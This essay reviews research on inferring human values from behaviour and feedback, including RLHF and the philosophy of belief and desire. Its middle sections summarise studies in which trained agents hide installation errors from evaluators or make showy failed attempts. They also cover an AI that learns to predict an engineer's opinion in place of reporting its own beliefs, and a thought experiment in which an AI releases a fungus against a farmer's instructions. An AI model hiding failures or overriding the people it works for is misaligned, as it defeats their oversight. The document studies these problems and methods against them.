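These results require the observer to know which bias the person has. When Chan and colleagues assumed that a biased agent was noisily rational, the inferred reward could be worse than a guess made without watching the agent. Knowing the type of bias but not its strength was often enough to do better than assuming noisy rationality. The researchers used simulations partly because an experiment on real people would have had to infer their rewards first, using assumptions about their biases.

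### Getting the mistakes wrong

Shah and colleagues describe a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. She probably underestimated the work. But an AI that attributed her behaviour to hyperbolic discounting might conclude that she enjoys writing late at night, and delete the paper so that she could enjoy writing it again.

In a 2017 critique of misspecified models, which Shah and colleagues cite, Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans argue that accurate predictions don't protect against errors like this. Suppose someone does 99 days of dull work to achieve something on day 100. A model in which she simply enjoys dull work predicts 99% of her days correctly. A model with the right goal but a slightly inaccurate version of her plan could easily do worse, and a method that selects for accuracy would then choose the wrong goal. Evans had earlier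 helped develop methods that allow for specific biases, in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015), so he was not arguing against modelling people's mistakes.

An observer can also be wrong about which options a person had. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) gives the example of a shopper so distracted by flashy packaging that she never properly considers a cheaper product. A robot that doesn't realise this will conclude that she likes flashy packaging. In the worst case, a robot with the wrong list of options can learn the opposite of the real reward.

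In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong and Bhatia (2022) prove that small biases in a person's behaviour, if an adversary chooses them, can cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. For example, under the softmax rule, picking the worse of two options once in 10,000 choices implies a reward gap of about 9.2, and picking it once in a million implies a gap of about 13.8, although the behaviour differs by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. Hong and Bhatia also prove that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model of the person. Better models of human error are therefore worth having, but a designer still needs some reason to think those assumptions hold for a particular person.

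### Recent work on biased and inexperienced people

Recent methods cover more kinds of mistake, but they get around the no-free-lunch theorem by adding assumptions. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, infer from a person's actions what she tends to overlook. They tested the method on simulated drivers in real traffic scenes from the Waymo Open Dataset. It relies on a cognitive model of how attention affects planning, so it can identify attentional biases only if that model is roughly right.

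*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies people who are still finding out what they like, such as someone trying different kinds of film. In one version, the only assumption is that the person's average loss from choosing badly shrinks towards zero. An observer can then learn which option is best for her, but not how much she values the others. If she always chooses thrillers, she may like nothing else, or she may like every kind of film equally.

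In the other version, Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that her choices follow a softmax rule and that her estimates of her own rewards become accurate over time. An observer who knows how noisy her choices are can then work out how much she likes every option, up to an added constant, because she still occasionally picks the ones she likes less. Both versions assume that she eventually learns to choose fairly well, so neither fits someone who keeps the same false belief for years.

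## Can human feedback be corrected for what the evaluator could not see?

If developers know what an evaluator believed, they can correct her feedback for what she couldn't see, though even then her ratings may not be enough to identify her values. Her ratings don't reveal her beliefs, so developers need other evidence of what she believed.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a standard way to train language models. People compare pairs of outputs and choose the better one. Developers use these choices to fit a reward model, which scores outputs, and then train the language model to produce outputs that score highly. Each choice depends on both the evaluator's values and her beliefs about what the AI did. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early experiment in which evaluators watched videos of a simulated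 robot hand meant to grasp a ball. They sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball because they believed the hand was holding it, so their feedback rewarded the wrong movement even though they valued grasping.

To correct such feedback, developers have to apply the substitution rule during training, replacing the evaluator's beliefs about what the AI did with a record of what it actually did.

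### The belief matrix

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, model an evaluator who sees only part of each episode. An episode s has a return G(s), which is its total value to her. She sees an observation o, such as a log file, and assigns a probability B(s | o) to each episode that might have produced it. Her rating of o is the return she expects:

rating(o) = Σₛ B(s | o) · G(s)

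When she compares two observations, a softmax rule makes her more likely to choose the one with the higher rating.

Suppose an AI agent has to install a program, and the evaluator sees only the log. The log is empty if the installation succeeds, but also if it fails and the agent discards the error message. When the evaluator sees an empty log, she thinks there is an 80% chance that the installation succeeded. The *belief matrix* B lists her probabilities, with a row for each thing she might see and a column for each thing that might have happened.

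| What she sees | Success | Hidden failure | Nothing attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty log | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| "Nothing attempted" | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose success is worth 10 to her, a hidden failure −10 and doing nothing 0. She rates an empty log at 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−10) = 6. Success and hidden failure both produce an empty log, so they get the same rating. Standard RLHF treats the rating as the value of whatever the agent did, so it gives the agent no reason to prefer success.

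Knowing the belief matrix doesn't fully solve the problem. Suppose success were worth only 5 to her and a hidden failure 10. An empty log would still rate 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 10 = 6, and she would make the same choices. The difference between the two sets of returns is −5 for success, 20 for a hidden failure and 0 for doing nothing, and its average in every row of the matrix is zero. In general, if G′ is any set of returns for which BG′ = 0, then

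B(G + G′) = BG + BG′ = BG

Her ratings depend only on BG, so no amount of feedback can distinguish G from G + G′. An AI that inferred G + G′ would deliberately break the installation and hide the error.

### Policies that look better than they are

Standard RLHF finds the policy with the best average rating, which may not have the best average return. The gap between a policy's average rating and its average return equals how much the evaluator overestimates its episodes, on average, minus how much she underestimates them.

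Suppose training chooses a policy that looks better to the evaluator than the best one but is actually worse. She must then overestimate it more than the best one, underestimate it less, or both. Lang and colleagues call it *deceptive inflation* when a policy gains by raising her overestimates, and *overjustification* when it sacrifices real value while reducing her underestimates. They prove that at least one of these must occur here if a given episode always produces the same observation.

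In the main example, an agent installs graphics drivers for a reward of 1 and may then try to install CUDA, a software package that needs them. Installing CUDA successfully adds 10. A failed attempt subtracts 5, or 6 if the agent hides the failure. A successful installation always appears in the log, so if CUDA isn't there, the agent either stopped after the drivers or hid a failure.

The table compares two cases. In the first, CUDA has a 50% chance of working, and an evaluator who sees no mention of it thinks a hidden failure is 50% likely. In the second, these figures are 10% and 90%.

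| What the agent does after the drivers | Case 1: real value | Case 1: average rating | Case 2: real value | Case 2: average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Tries CUDA and logs any error | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides any error | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the first case, an agent that hides errors gets a rating of 11 when CUDA works. When CUDA fails, the evaluator rates the agent −2, the average of 1 for stopping and −5 for installing the drivers and then hiding a failure. The average of 11 and −2 is 4.5, so training selects the agent that hides errors. Training would still select this agent as long as the evaluator thought the probability of a hidden failure was below 5/6, because she would then rate silence above an honest error message.

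Making the evaluator more suspicious doesn't necessarily help. In the second case, the agent should stop after installing the drivers, but the evaluator would probably then assume it was hiding a failure. Training therefore selects an agent that attempts a hopeless installation where the evaluator can see it, to show that it isn't hiding anything.

Standard RLHF and policy alignment both evaluate actions using a person's own beliefs, but policy alignment uses the probabilities she would have if she knew what the AI did and what evidence it had. In RLHF she knows only what she sees, so an agent can improve its rating by controlling what she sees. Lang and colleagues prove that this problem disappears if the evaluator knows exactly which policy the agent follows and reasons perfectly about its effects. If she knew that the agent always hid errors, she would be certain that silence meant failure.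 In the first case, the agent's average rating would fall from 4.5 to its real value of 3.

### When a known belief matrix is enough

The ambiguity is smaller if an episode's return is the sum of the rewards for the states the agent passes through. Lang and colleagues prove that, apart from adding the same constant to every return, the only alternatives left are returns that come from rewards for individual states and leave every rating unchanged. So if G′ = 0 is the only solution to BG′ = 0 that comes from state rewards, the feedback determines what the evaluator values.

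This happens in their second example. An agent installs Python and may then install NumPy, a Python library. By default, the log reports a NumPy installation only if it fails, so the evaluator can't tell whether the agent installed NumPy successfully or stopped after Python. But she can recognise three other episodes: doing nothing, failing to install NumPy without Python, and failing to install it after Python. Adding the returns of the first and third and subtracting the return of the second gives the return from stopping after Python. The return from installing both can then be calculated from her rating of the ambiguous log.

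Some ambiguity remains in the CUDA example. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent was set to discard errors, so we can learn only an average of the two returns from the ratings. If the evaluator thinks the two settings are equally likely, we can add 20 to the return of one and subtract 20 from the other without changing any rating. An AI that inferred the altered returns could have a strong incentive to discard errors.

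Lang and colleagues tested the correction on a simulated evaluator. They gave a learning algorithm the evaluator's exact choice probabilities for all 28 pairs of episodes, fitted a reward for each state, and computed the best policy for those rewards. One version assumed that the evaluator saw everything, and the other used her belief matrix. They ran each version ten times in each setting, and all ten runs produced the same policy.

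| Task and chance of success | What she believes when the log is silent | Policy from standard RLHF | Policy using the belief matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% | 50% likely that the agent hid a failure | Hides errors | Hides errors |
| CUDA, 10% | 90% likely that the agent hid a failure | Tries CUDA and logs errors | Stops after the drivers (best) |
| NumPy, 50% | 90% likely that NumPy installed quietly | Stops after Python | Installs NumPy quietly (best) |
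| NumPy, 50% | 10% likely that NumPy installed quietly | Installs NumPy with a long log she dislikes | Installs NumPy quietly (best) |

The belief matrix led to the best policy in three of the four settings, and standard RLHF in none. Lang and colleagues attribute the failure in the first row to the remaining ambiguity. The second row had the same ambiguity, and they attribute the success there to luck. The experiment shows that the correction can work when the matrix is exactly right, but a real evaluator wouldn't supply exact probabilities or a matrix.

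### Beliefs about features

Nobody forms a probability for every possible sequence of events on a computer. Lang and Forré therefore assume that an evaluator thinks in terms of *features*, such as whether a program works. Their *human belief model* describes how strongly each feature is present in each episode, and how strongly she believes it is present given what she sees. If λ_f(s) is the real strength of feature f in episode s, ε_f(o) is the strength she believes it has, and R_f is how much she values it, then

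return(s) = Σ_f λ_f(s) · R_f

rating(o) = Σ_f ε_f(o) · R_f

Developers who know the λ's and ε's can try to solve for the R's. This reverses the tennis study that Rawat and Rust describe, which used a known reward to infer the players' beliefs.

The installation example needs two features, "the program works" and "the agent hid a failure", with values w and h. The evaluator's rating of an empty log gives one equation, 0.8w + 0.2h = 6. Suppose she also watches a demonstration in which the program clearly works, and rates it 10. Then w = 10, so h = −10. The developers have learned how much she dislikes hidden failures, although she has never knowingly seen one.

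Lang and Forré call a belief model *complete* when ratings determine the return of every possible episode. This holds if the features of every possible episode are a weighted sum of the features she expects given different observations. Here, a hidden failure has features (0, 1), which is five times her belief about the empty log, (0.8, 0.2), minus four times her belief about the demonstration, (1, 0). She rates the empty log 6 and the demonstration 10, so the hidden failure's return is 5 × 6 − 4 × 10 = −10. If she only saw empty logs, the model would be incomplete.

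### Covering the evaluator's beliefs

Developers don't know exactly which features an evaluator uses. Lang and Forré show that developers can use a different model if it *covers* the evaluator's model, meaning that it can represent every combination of returns and ratings that her model allows. If the covering model is also complete, it recovers the right returns.

A model covers the evaluator's model if a linear translation turns its features into hers and matches her beliefs about each observation. For example, a model could have one feature for failures that leave a computer insecure and another for harmless failures. It would still cover the model of an evaluator who treats all failures alike, because adding the two features gives her single failure feature.

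The richer model has three unknown values, so the empty log and the demonstration no longer determine them all. The developers need another rating, for an observation that changes the balance between the two kinds of failure. A model with thousands of features is more likely to cover an evaluator's beliefs, but it may need far more varied feedback to be complete.

Lang and Forré suggest building a covering model from a foundation model, a large AI model trained on broad data. Researchers already use *sparse autoencoders* to translate a language model's internal numbers linearly into features that people recognise. If a similar translation can produce the evaluator's features, developers could use the internal numbers without naming her features. They present this as a preliminary proposal and did not test it.

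The foundation model would also have to represent the evaluator's mistakes. If it detects a hidden failure that she would miss, it represents the episode more accurately than she does but explains her rating incorrectly. The developers would have to adapt it to predict her beliefs from what she sees.

### Where the belief model comes from

The developers could try to infer the evaluator's beliefs from her ratings, but they would face the same ambiguity as an observer who infers beliefs from bets. Even if they know success is worth 10 to her, her rating of 6 for an empty log fits many explanations. The last column shows how an AI would score an installation it thinks has a 60% chance of success and would otherwise fail without a trace.

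| Her probability that an empty log means success | Value of a hidden failure to her | Her rating of an empty log | The AI's score for the attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 | 6 | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 |
| 0.8 | −10 | 6 | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2 |
| 0.9 | −30 | 6 | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−30) = −6 |

She may be suspicious but not mind hidden failures, or she may be trusting and hate them. The AI should make the attempt under the first two explanations and do nothing under the third. Lang and colleagues prove that if knowing the belief matrix exactly would leave no ambiguity, small enough errors in the matrix cause only small errors in the inferred returns. How small the errors must be depends on the example. Here, changing her probability from 0.8 to 0.9 changes the inferred value of a hidden failure by 20.

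The developers could instead derive her beliefs by assuming she reasons by Bayes' rule. They would still need to know what she expected of the agent beforehand, including how likely she thought it was to hide errors.

A more promising approach is to ask the evaluator, before she rates an empty log, how likely she thinks it is that the program works. Training suits this unusually well because she probably has no personal stake in a test installation, so a scoring rule can reward honest forecasts without the distortion that affected Mr Smith. The developers can also check the true state of the computer, which lets them separate her mistakes from her values in a way few other situations allow.

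This gives them a belief model without first separating beliefs from values in her ratings, but they still have to decide what to ask about. "Does the program work?" is a question about the facts, but "Is the answer helpful?" also depends on what she wants from an answer. At the extreme, the developers could use a single feature, "how good the episode was". Such a model fits any ratings, but they would have to know her values already to apply it to what really happened.

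### Giving the evaluator a better view

If the AI told the evaluator what happened, her beliefs would need less correction. Training an AI to report what it knows about things its developers can't observe is called *eliciting latent knowledge*. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) shows that feedback on the AI's answers can't guarantee that it will report what it knows. Suppose an engineer trains an AI to say whether code is correct by marking its answers. The AI could learn to report what it believes or to predict what the engineer will think. If she makes mistakes that the AI can learn to predict, every AI that earns the best possible marks will predict her opinion rather than report what it believes.

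The risk remains even if the engineer makes no mistakes in training, as long as they would make some on harder code. The honest AI and the dishonest one both earn full marks in training, so a method that judges them only by performance might produce either. Friedl and colleagues don't show that the dishonest one is more likely. They suggest using evidence from inside the AI as well as its answers.

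Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, object that belief models require developers to specify the evaluator's possible beliefs by hand, which doesn't work for open-ended tasks. They train a second AI, a monitor, to look for deception in the full record of each episode. A fixed verifier checks the monitor's accusations and penalises the agent for those the record supports. In the first CUDA case, hiding errors raised the agent's rating from 3.5 to 4.5, and the installation failed half the time. If the monitor caught every hidden failure, a penalty of more than 2 for each would give the agent a higher average score for being honest.

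Li and colleagues prove that with a perfect verifier and a large enough penalty, the agent is honest whenever the agent and the monitor each respond optimally. The result still holds if the verifier's errors are small enough and the penalty makes up for them. In tests on language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, the method reduced deception in a role-playing task by 26.0% more than the best alternative, and it increased success without deception by 15.3% on a search task and 39.8% on a shopping task. It also worked when the monitor was noticeably less capable than the agent.

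The method doesn't require a model of the evaluator's beliefs, but it corrects only errors caused by deception. In the second CUDA case, the agent attempted the hopeless installation in full view, so the monitor would find no deception. The agent would still avoid stopping after installing the drivers, because the evaluator would mistake its silence for a hidden failure.

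## Do people have separate beliefs and values in the first place?

People probably do have separate beliefs and values for most of the decisions an assistant would make, though some of their attitudes don't divide cleanly. The ambiguity in their choices doesn't show whether beliefs and values are separate. A doctor who can't tell from a cough whether a patient has a cold or flu shouldn't conclude that they are the same illness. But choices would be just as ambiguous if beliefs and values weren't separate, so the claim that they are needs other evidence.

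### Two kinds of mental state

Realists hold that belief and desire are distinct mental states with different causes and effects. If the woman in the taxi reads a closure notice, she becomes less confident that the bridge is open, but she wants to catch her flight as much as before. Deciding that she would rather stay at home gives her no reason to think the bridge is shut.

In 1957, the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe illustrated a related difference with a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the shopper has butter on his list but comes home with margarine, he bought the wrong thing. If the detective wrote down butter, the detective should correct the list. Beliefs are like the detective's list, because they should fit the world, and desires are like the shopper's.

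Beliefs can be judged by how close they are to the truth, which doesn't depend on what anyone wants. Joyce (1998) used this standard to argue that degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability. Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, points out that Joyce's argument doesn't connect those probabilities to action. The missing connection is a gap in a theory of choice, but it helps the realist, who wants to show that belief is more than a part of preference.

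Realists can accept that beliefs and desires affect each other. People believe things because they want them to be true, and someone who hears that a restaurant has a new chef may stop wanting to eat there. The usual explanation is that she still wants a good meal but has changed her mind about where to get one. In his formal work, the philosopher David Lewis assumed that what people value for its own sake never changes. He also called this assumption a "dire" over-simplification, according to *Representation Theorems and Radical Interpretation* (Elliott, 2021). So evidence and values are only roughly independent, even in theories that treat belief and desire as different states.

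### What representation theorems show

Constructivists, who treat probability and utility as a summary of preferences, can point out that representation theorems derive both from preferences alone. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, reply that a possible representation needn't be accurate, since we can also represent a bank machine as a human teller who never tires.

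They also imagine that Sherlock Holmes, who maximises expected utility, is hit on the head. The blow gives him the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences unchanged. He is confident that a certain plan would endanger Irene Adler, and he wants her in danger, yet he prefers a plan that keeps her safe. Savage's theorem would still assign him his old probabilities and utilities.

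A constructivist would say this story is impossible. Meacham and Weisberg answer that the theorem doesn't rule the story out, so the constructivist needs a further assumption linking preferences to beliefs and desires. If that assumption is a claim about human psychology, the evidence is against it. Many people would drive across town to save $10 on a $50 grocery bill, but not to save $10 on a $2,295 computer. Some people know that cockroaches are harmless and still leave the room rather than brush one off a desk.

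We could save the assumption by saying that these shoppers really enjoy a bargain more when the price is low. But then "utility" would just mean whatever is left of a preference after we take out belief. Expected utility is also not clearly the best explanation of people's preferences, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests it is. Meacham and Weisberg argue that rivals such as cumulative prospect theory predict real choices better.

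The constructivist could instead make the assumption true by definition, by defining "belief" and "utility" as the numbers that the theorem produces. But most people violate the axioms, so by this definition they have no beliefs or utilities. Anyone who did have them would maximise expected utility automatically, and there would be no point in advising people to do so.

Meacham and Weisberg prefer to start with the everyday ideas of confidence and desire and let psychologists refine them. Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that degree of belief is a basic concept that we should not expect to define in terms of bets or preferences. Both views allow evidence other than choices, such as what people say they believe.

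Zynda, in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, showed in 2000 that preferences don't even establish that a person's degrees of belief obey the laws of probability. Suppose we replace each of the taxi passenger's probabilities p with 9p + 1. The bridge being open gets 9.1, its being shut gets 1.9, and a certainty gets 10. To score an act, multiply the utility of each outcome by the new number for that outcome, subtract the utility once, and add up the results:

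Bridge: (9.1 × 100 − 100) + (1.9 × 0 − 0) = 810

Ring road: 10 × 70 − 70 = 630

These are nine times the original scores of 90 and 70, so she makes the same choice. But 9.1 and 1.9 add up to 11, not 10, so the new numbers break the addition law for probabilities.

*Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* treats this as a change of notation. We could measure length on a scale where we multiply the lengths of two planks laid end to end instead of adding them, without changing the planks. Realists can accept both sets of numbers as descriptions of the same beliefs.

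Savage rescaling is a bigger change. Expected utility theory allows a person to have any combination of probabilities and utilities, so a mere change of notation should translate the utilities on their own, giving each old utility one new value. Rescaling instead turned the ring road's 70 into two values, 126 with the bridge open and 14 with it shut. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* therefore concludes that the original and rescaled pairs of probabilities and utilities describe different psychologies. For a realist, the pairs belong to two women who would make the same choices, and a taxi that attributes the wrong pair to its passenger has made a mistake. For a constructivist, there is one woman and two ways of describing her, so the substitution rule has no correct answer until someone chooses a convention.

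### Making sense of a whole person

Interpretivists take a position between these two. They think people really have beliefs and desires, but that the right ones to attribute are the ones that make the best overall sense of the person. In *Radical Interpretation* (1974), Lewis asked how we could work out what a man named Karl believes and wants if we knew every physical fact about him, including the charge of each particle in his body, his history and what he would do in other circumstances.

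Lewis's answer was to look for states that play the roles common sense gives to belief and desire. Evidence changes beliefs, and beliefs and desires together produce actions. But Elliott explains that many different attributions of belief and desire fit these roles perfectly, even if Karl is an ideal decision-maker. Elliott's numbers fit a case where Karl gives money to a charity that works in a village he will never visit, and he will never learn what his money achieved.

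| What the money achieves | First description: probability | First description: value | Second description: probability | Second description: value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/6 | 3 | 1/2 | 7 |
| A well | 1/3 | 6 | 1/2 | 7 |
| A well and a school | 1/2 | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| Average value of giving | | 7 | | 7 |

Under the first description, Karl hopes to help the village and thinks he probably will. Under the second, he doesn't care whether his money pays for a well, and he would be sorry if it also paid for a school. Both descriptions fit everything he will ever do or see.

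Lewis used a principle of *charity* to reject descriptions like the second. We should attribute to Karl the attitudes that would be reasonable for someone who has lived his life. If he has read the charity's leaflets about its schools, it would be strange for him to be certain that it won't build one. Donald Davidson, another leading interpretivist, held that we can interpret people only if we assume they are mostly rational and have mostly true beliefs.

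An AI that interpreted a person's beliefs as being as true as possible would repeat the error of assuming rational expectations. It might decide that the woman in the taxi knew the bridge was shut and wanted to miss her flight. Lewis's principle lets the AI attribute a false belief to her, because someone who hadn't seen the notice could reasonably think the bridge was open. Charity is also a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann said an observer needs.

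In his *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), Lewis wrote that he had stated the problem too individualistically. On his later view, a brain state counts as a certain belief because of what it typically does in people, even if it does something different in Karl. A person can then have a belief that doesn't affect his behaviour in the usual way, as Holmes does after the blow to his head. This view also makes facts about other people evidence about what Karl believes.

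The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* describes the view that there can never be a single correct way to determine what someone means and believes. If two interpretations tie for best, interpretivists usually conclude that there is no fact about which is right. The separation between beliefs and values is therefore approximate. It may not matter whether the woman's probability for the bridge is 0.88 or 0.92, because the taxi would choose the same route. A tie would be more serious if the two interpretations led to different routes, since more information about her couldn't break it.

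### Probability as a measure of caring

Another view is that probability is partly a matter of what a person cares about. In *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, the computer engineer Wei Dai considers four readings of the weights we give to possible worlds. If only one world is real, the weights could be beliefs about which one it is. If all of them are real, the weights could be beliefs about which one we are in. Some worlds could also be more real than others, and the weights could measure how real each one is. Wei Dai leans towards the fourth reading, in which all possible worlds are real and the weights measure how much a person cares about each.

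The argument for this reading starts with prior probabilities, the ones a person should have before seeing any evidence. They are supposed to represent complete ignorance, but any choice of numbers seems to contain information. Even a rule that favours worlds a short computer program could generate depends on the choice of programming language. This arbitrariness is easier to defend if priors are values, because people are allowed to have arbitrary values. Vladimir Nesov, who found the alignment version of the Jeffrey–Bolker ambiguity, similarly treats prior probability and utility as two parts of a single preference.

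On this view, the taxi passenger's 0.9 means that nine tenths of her concern is for worlds where the bridge is open. The taxi can't know better than she does how much she cares about those worlds, so replacing her prior with its own would override her values. The taxi could still use the closure notice, because that only adds evidence to her prior. The caring view therefore rules out the substitution rule in the cases where the ambiguity matters.

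One reader objected that if probabilities are a matter of taste, we might as well care only about worlds where everything turns out well. One reply is that we don't choose what we care about. If someone accepts that every possible world exists but still wouldn't put all their savings into lottery tickets, they already care about worlds where they lose. The reader also remembered trying wishful thinking when younger and finding that it didn't work, which seemed to be evidence about the world rather than about anyone's values.

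The caring view is most natural for someone who believes that all possible worlds are real. The woman in the taxi probably thinks there is one bridge and wants to know whether it is open. She may also care a great deal about something she thinks unlikely, such as a crash, and most people would say that how much she worries about it is different from how likely she thinks it is. These are reasons to keep separating ordinary beliefs from values, but they are weaker for priors that nobody has any evidence about.

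### Moral convictions

Even if realists are right about bridges and flights, moral convictions are harder to classify. A woman who thinks she ought to visit her aunt seems to have a belief, since she can doubt it, argue for it and change her mind. But the conviction also makes her want to go. If it is a belief, the substitution rule would seem to require an AI to replace it with the AI's own belief about whether she ought to go.

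Lewis argued in *Desire as Belief* (1988) that a desire can't simply be a belief about what is good. Suppose the woman's desire to visit always equals her probability that visiting would be good. Let A be "I visit my aunt" and G be "visiting would be good". She gives a probability of 1/4 to each of the four combinations of A and G being true or false. Her probability for G is then 1/2, so the desirability of A should also be 1/2.

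Now a friend tells her, truthfully, that at least one of A and G is true. This rules out the case where both are false and leaves three equally likely cases:

P(G) = 2/3

P(G | A) = 1/2

Her friend's news leaves both cases in which A is true possible and equally likely, so by Jeffrey's averaging rule the desirability of A is still 1/2. But her probability for G has risen to 2/3, so her desire for A no longer equals her belief in G.

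Huw Price replied in 1989 that we should instead compare her desire with how likely she thinks the visit is to be good if she makes it, which is P(G | A). This is 1/2 both before and after the news, so the contradiction disappears. Lewis objected in 1996 that Price's version gives everyone the same basic desire, for whatever is good, and doesn't turn desire into belief.

Price's version would be a serious problem for the substitution rule if it were true of every desire. All of a person's values would then depend on her beliefs about goodness, so an AI that trusted its own ethics could override any of them. But Price's version seems unlikely to be true of a preference for window seats. If it is true only of moral convictions, the separation between beliefs and values is approximate, and a designer can decide to count those convictions as values.

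The AI could still correct the factual beliefs behind them. For example, the woman may think she should visit her aunt because her aunt is lonely, when the AI knows that her aunt is on a cruise with friends. It is less clear what the AI should do if the woman is unsure how much people owe their relatives. A better-informed adviser could, it seems, reduce her uncertainty, but nobody can check a moral probability the way they can check a traffic forecast.

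### Words that describe and evaluate

Some ordinary words are mixed in the same way. Calling someone cruel both describes what they do and condemns it. Bernard Williams called concepts like this *thick*, in contrast to thin ones such as "good" and "wrong", which evaluate but describe very little.

Suppose a man tells his AI shopping assistant not to buy eggs from farms that are cruel to hens. The AI knows far more about farming than he does. But whether a farm is cruel depends partly on how much the hens suffer and partly on what he thinks people may do to hens for cheap eggs. The AI should presumably use its own view of how much the hens suffer and his view of what people may do to them.

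The simplest division, which defines cruelty as causing needless suffering and then adds disapproval, leaves a value judgment in the definition, because "needless" is partly a judgment about which purposes justify suffering. John McDowell argued in 1981 that there may be no neutral description that picks out all the right cases. A climber who sets a friend's broken leg without anaesthetic causes terrible pain but isn't cruel, while a parent who refuses to speak to a child for a week may be. To apply the word to a new case, we have to understand what people who use it care about.

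The AI can still separate the two without a neutral definition of "cruel". It can tell the man what happens on a particular farm and ask whether he would call it cruel, or predict his answer from earlier ones. The evaluation is then his, based on facts the AI supplies. But the AI can't learn his value once, as a fixed utility over neutral facts, and apply it everywhere. Its choice of which facts to mention will also influence his answer.

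### Valuing things that may not exist

The AI's better model of the world may also leave out things that a person values, a problem John Wentworth described in *The Pointers Problem* (2020). People mostly care about things they infer rather than sense directly, such as trees, cars and other people's happiness, which are *latent variables* in their models of the world. A person's utility is a function of the latent variables in her own model, so an AI with a different model has to find out what, if anything, those variables correspond to in its own.

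An AI can't avoid this by satisfying the person's estimates of these things. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. Some of the worlds contain a genocide, but the pictures rarely show it. The person ranks such a world low only when the pictures happen to include a news photograph of a mass grave. The AI may conclude that people prefer genocides that stay out of the news. But the person wants there to be no genocide, whether or not anyone tells them about it.

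So the AI has to aim at the real things that a person's values are about, which is a problem if those things don't exist. Wentworth's example is someone who values the happiness of ghosts. Suppose a man leaves a lamp lit every night so that his grandmother's ghost won't be lonely, and an AI with no ghosts in its model runs his house. The substitution rule requires his utility, but his utility depends on how a ghost feels, and no outcome in the AI's model includes a ghost.

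The AI could decide that the lamp does no good and switch it off. It could decide that he really values his grandmother's memory, and leave it on. Or it could decide that he values his own peace of mind, and leave it on only while he still believes in the ghost. The AI could know his beliefs and utility exactly and still not know which of these translations to use, so this is a separate problem from inferring them.

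If the AI only thought that ghosts were very unlikely, it could still multiply the ghost's happiness by a tiny probability, and would probably switch off the lamp. Concepts that a better theory drops altogether are harder to handle. A medieval physician might want her patients' four humours to be in balance. Modern medicine has no humours. Health is the natural replacement for balance, but she may also have valued the moderate way of life she thought balance required.

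Many latent variables do have counterparts. Wentworth points out that trees are a pattern that recurs in many places, and that studying one tree helps to predict others. Even an alien with a very different view of the world would have reason to notice them. An AI and its user will nearly always mean the same thing by "flight" or "bridge", so in everyday cases this problem doesn't stop the AI from separating the user's beliefs from their values.

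One objection is that the AI should avoid translation by using the person's own model. The man's model contains his grandmother's ghost, so his utility makes sense within it. If he trusts that model, he would want the AI to use it too. Wentworth answers that the model may predict badly and may be unable to represent what the AI can do, just as a premodern thinker's model might be unable to represent genetic engineering. Whether an AI should accept these limitations depends on how much authority a person's beliefs should have.

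If a man values something that has no counterpart in the better model, his values can't be separated from his beliefs at all. The instruction "keep his utility and replace his beliefs" then has no definite result, and he has to decide what to value instead. People who stop believing in ghosts make this decision themselves. Some turn off the lamp they kept lit for their grandmother's ghost, while others leave it on in her memory.

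## Should the AI act on its own beliefs or the person's?

An AI should usually tell the person it acts for what it knows and let them decide. If it can't reach them, acting on what they would believe after seeing its evidence is safer than acting on its own beliefs, although someone who wrongly distrusts the AI will lose some of the benefit of its knowledge. Even an AI that can perfectly separate a person's beliefs from their values has to choose whose beliefs to act on.

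### The case for using the person's beliefs

Demski's *Policy Alignment* starts from the claim that, errors of reasoning aside, people want a helper to do what they would prefer it to do. The AI therefore needs only the person's ranking of its possible actions, given what it has observed, and it can learn this ranking without separating the person's beliefs from their values.

Demski's main case against the substitution rule is an urgent plan that the AI expects to do good but people expect to do harm, because their priors are very different. Suppose a farmer's AI can release a fungus that kills beetles but might ruin her crop. Success is worth 100 to her, a ruined crop −100, and doing nothing 0. She and the AI have read the same trial results, but the AI puts the chance of success at 95% and she puts it at 20%.

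AI: 0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × (−100) = 90

Farmer: 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × (−100) = −60

The fungus has to be released tonight, so there is no time for another trial. The AI releases it against her instructions if it follows the substitution rule, and does nothing if it follows policy alignment.

Demski accepts that an AI that cared about human values would probably have set up safeguards long before this point, because people want to be involved in big decisions. If the situation arose anyway, Demski thinks policy alignment would give the right result.

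One objection is that a person's utility function should already include any wish to have the AI follow her beliefs. The woman in the taxi, for example, might have taken 60 points off any trip on which a machine overruled her. But the farmer may not mind being overruled, and may object only because she expects to lose her crop. That expectation is a belief, so an AI that considers only her utilities would have no reason to stop. Demski thinks an AI using the substitution rule would not generally turn itself into one that uses policy alignment, but isn't sure.

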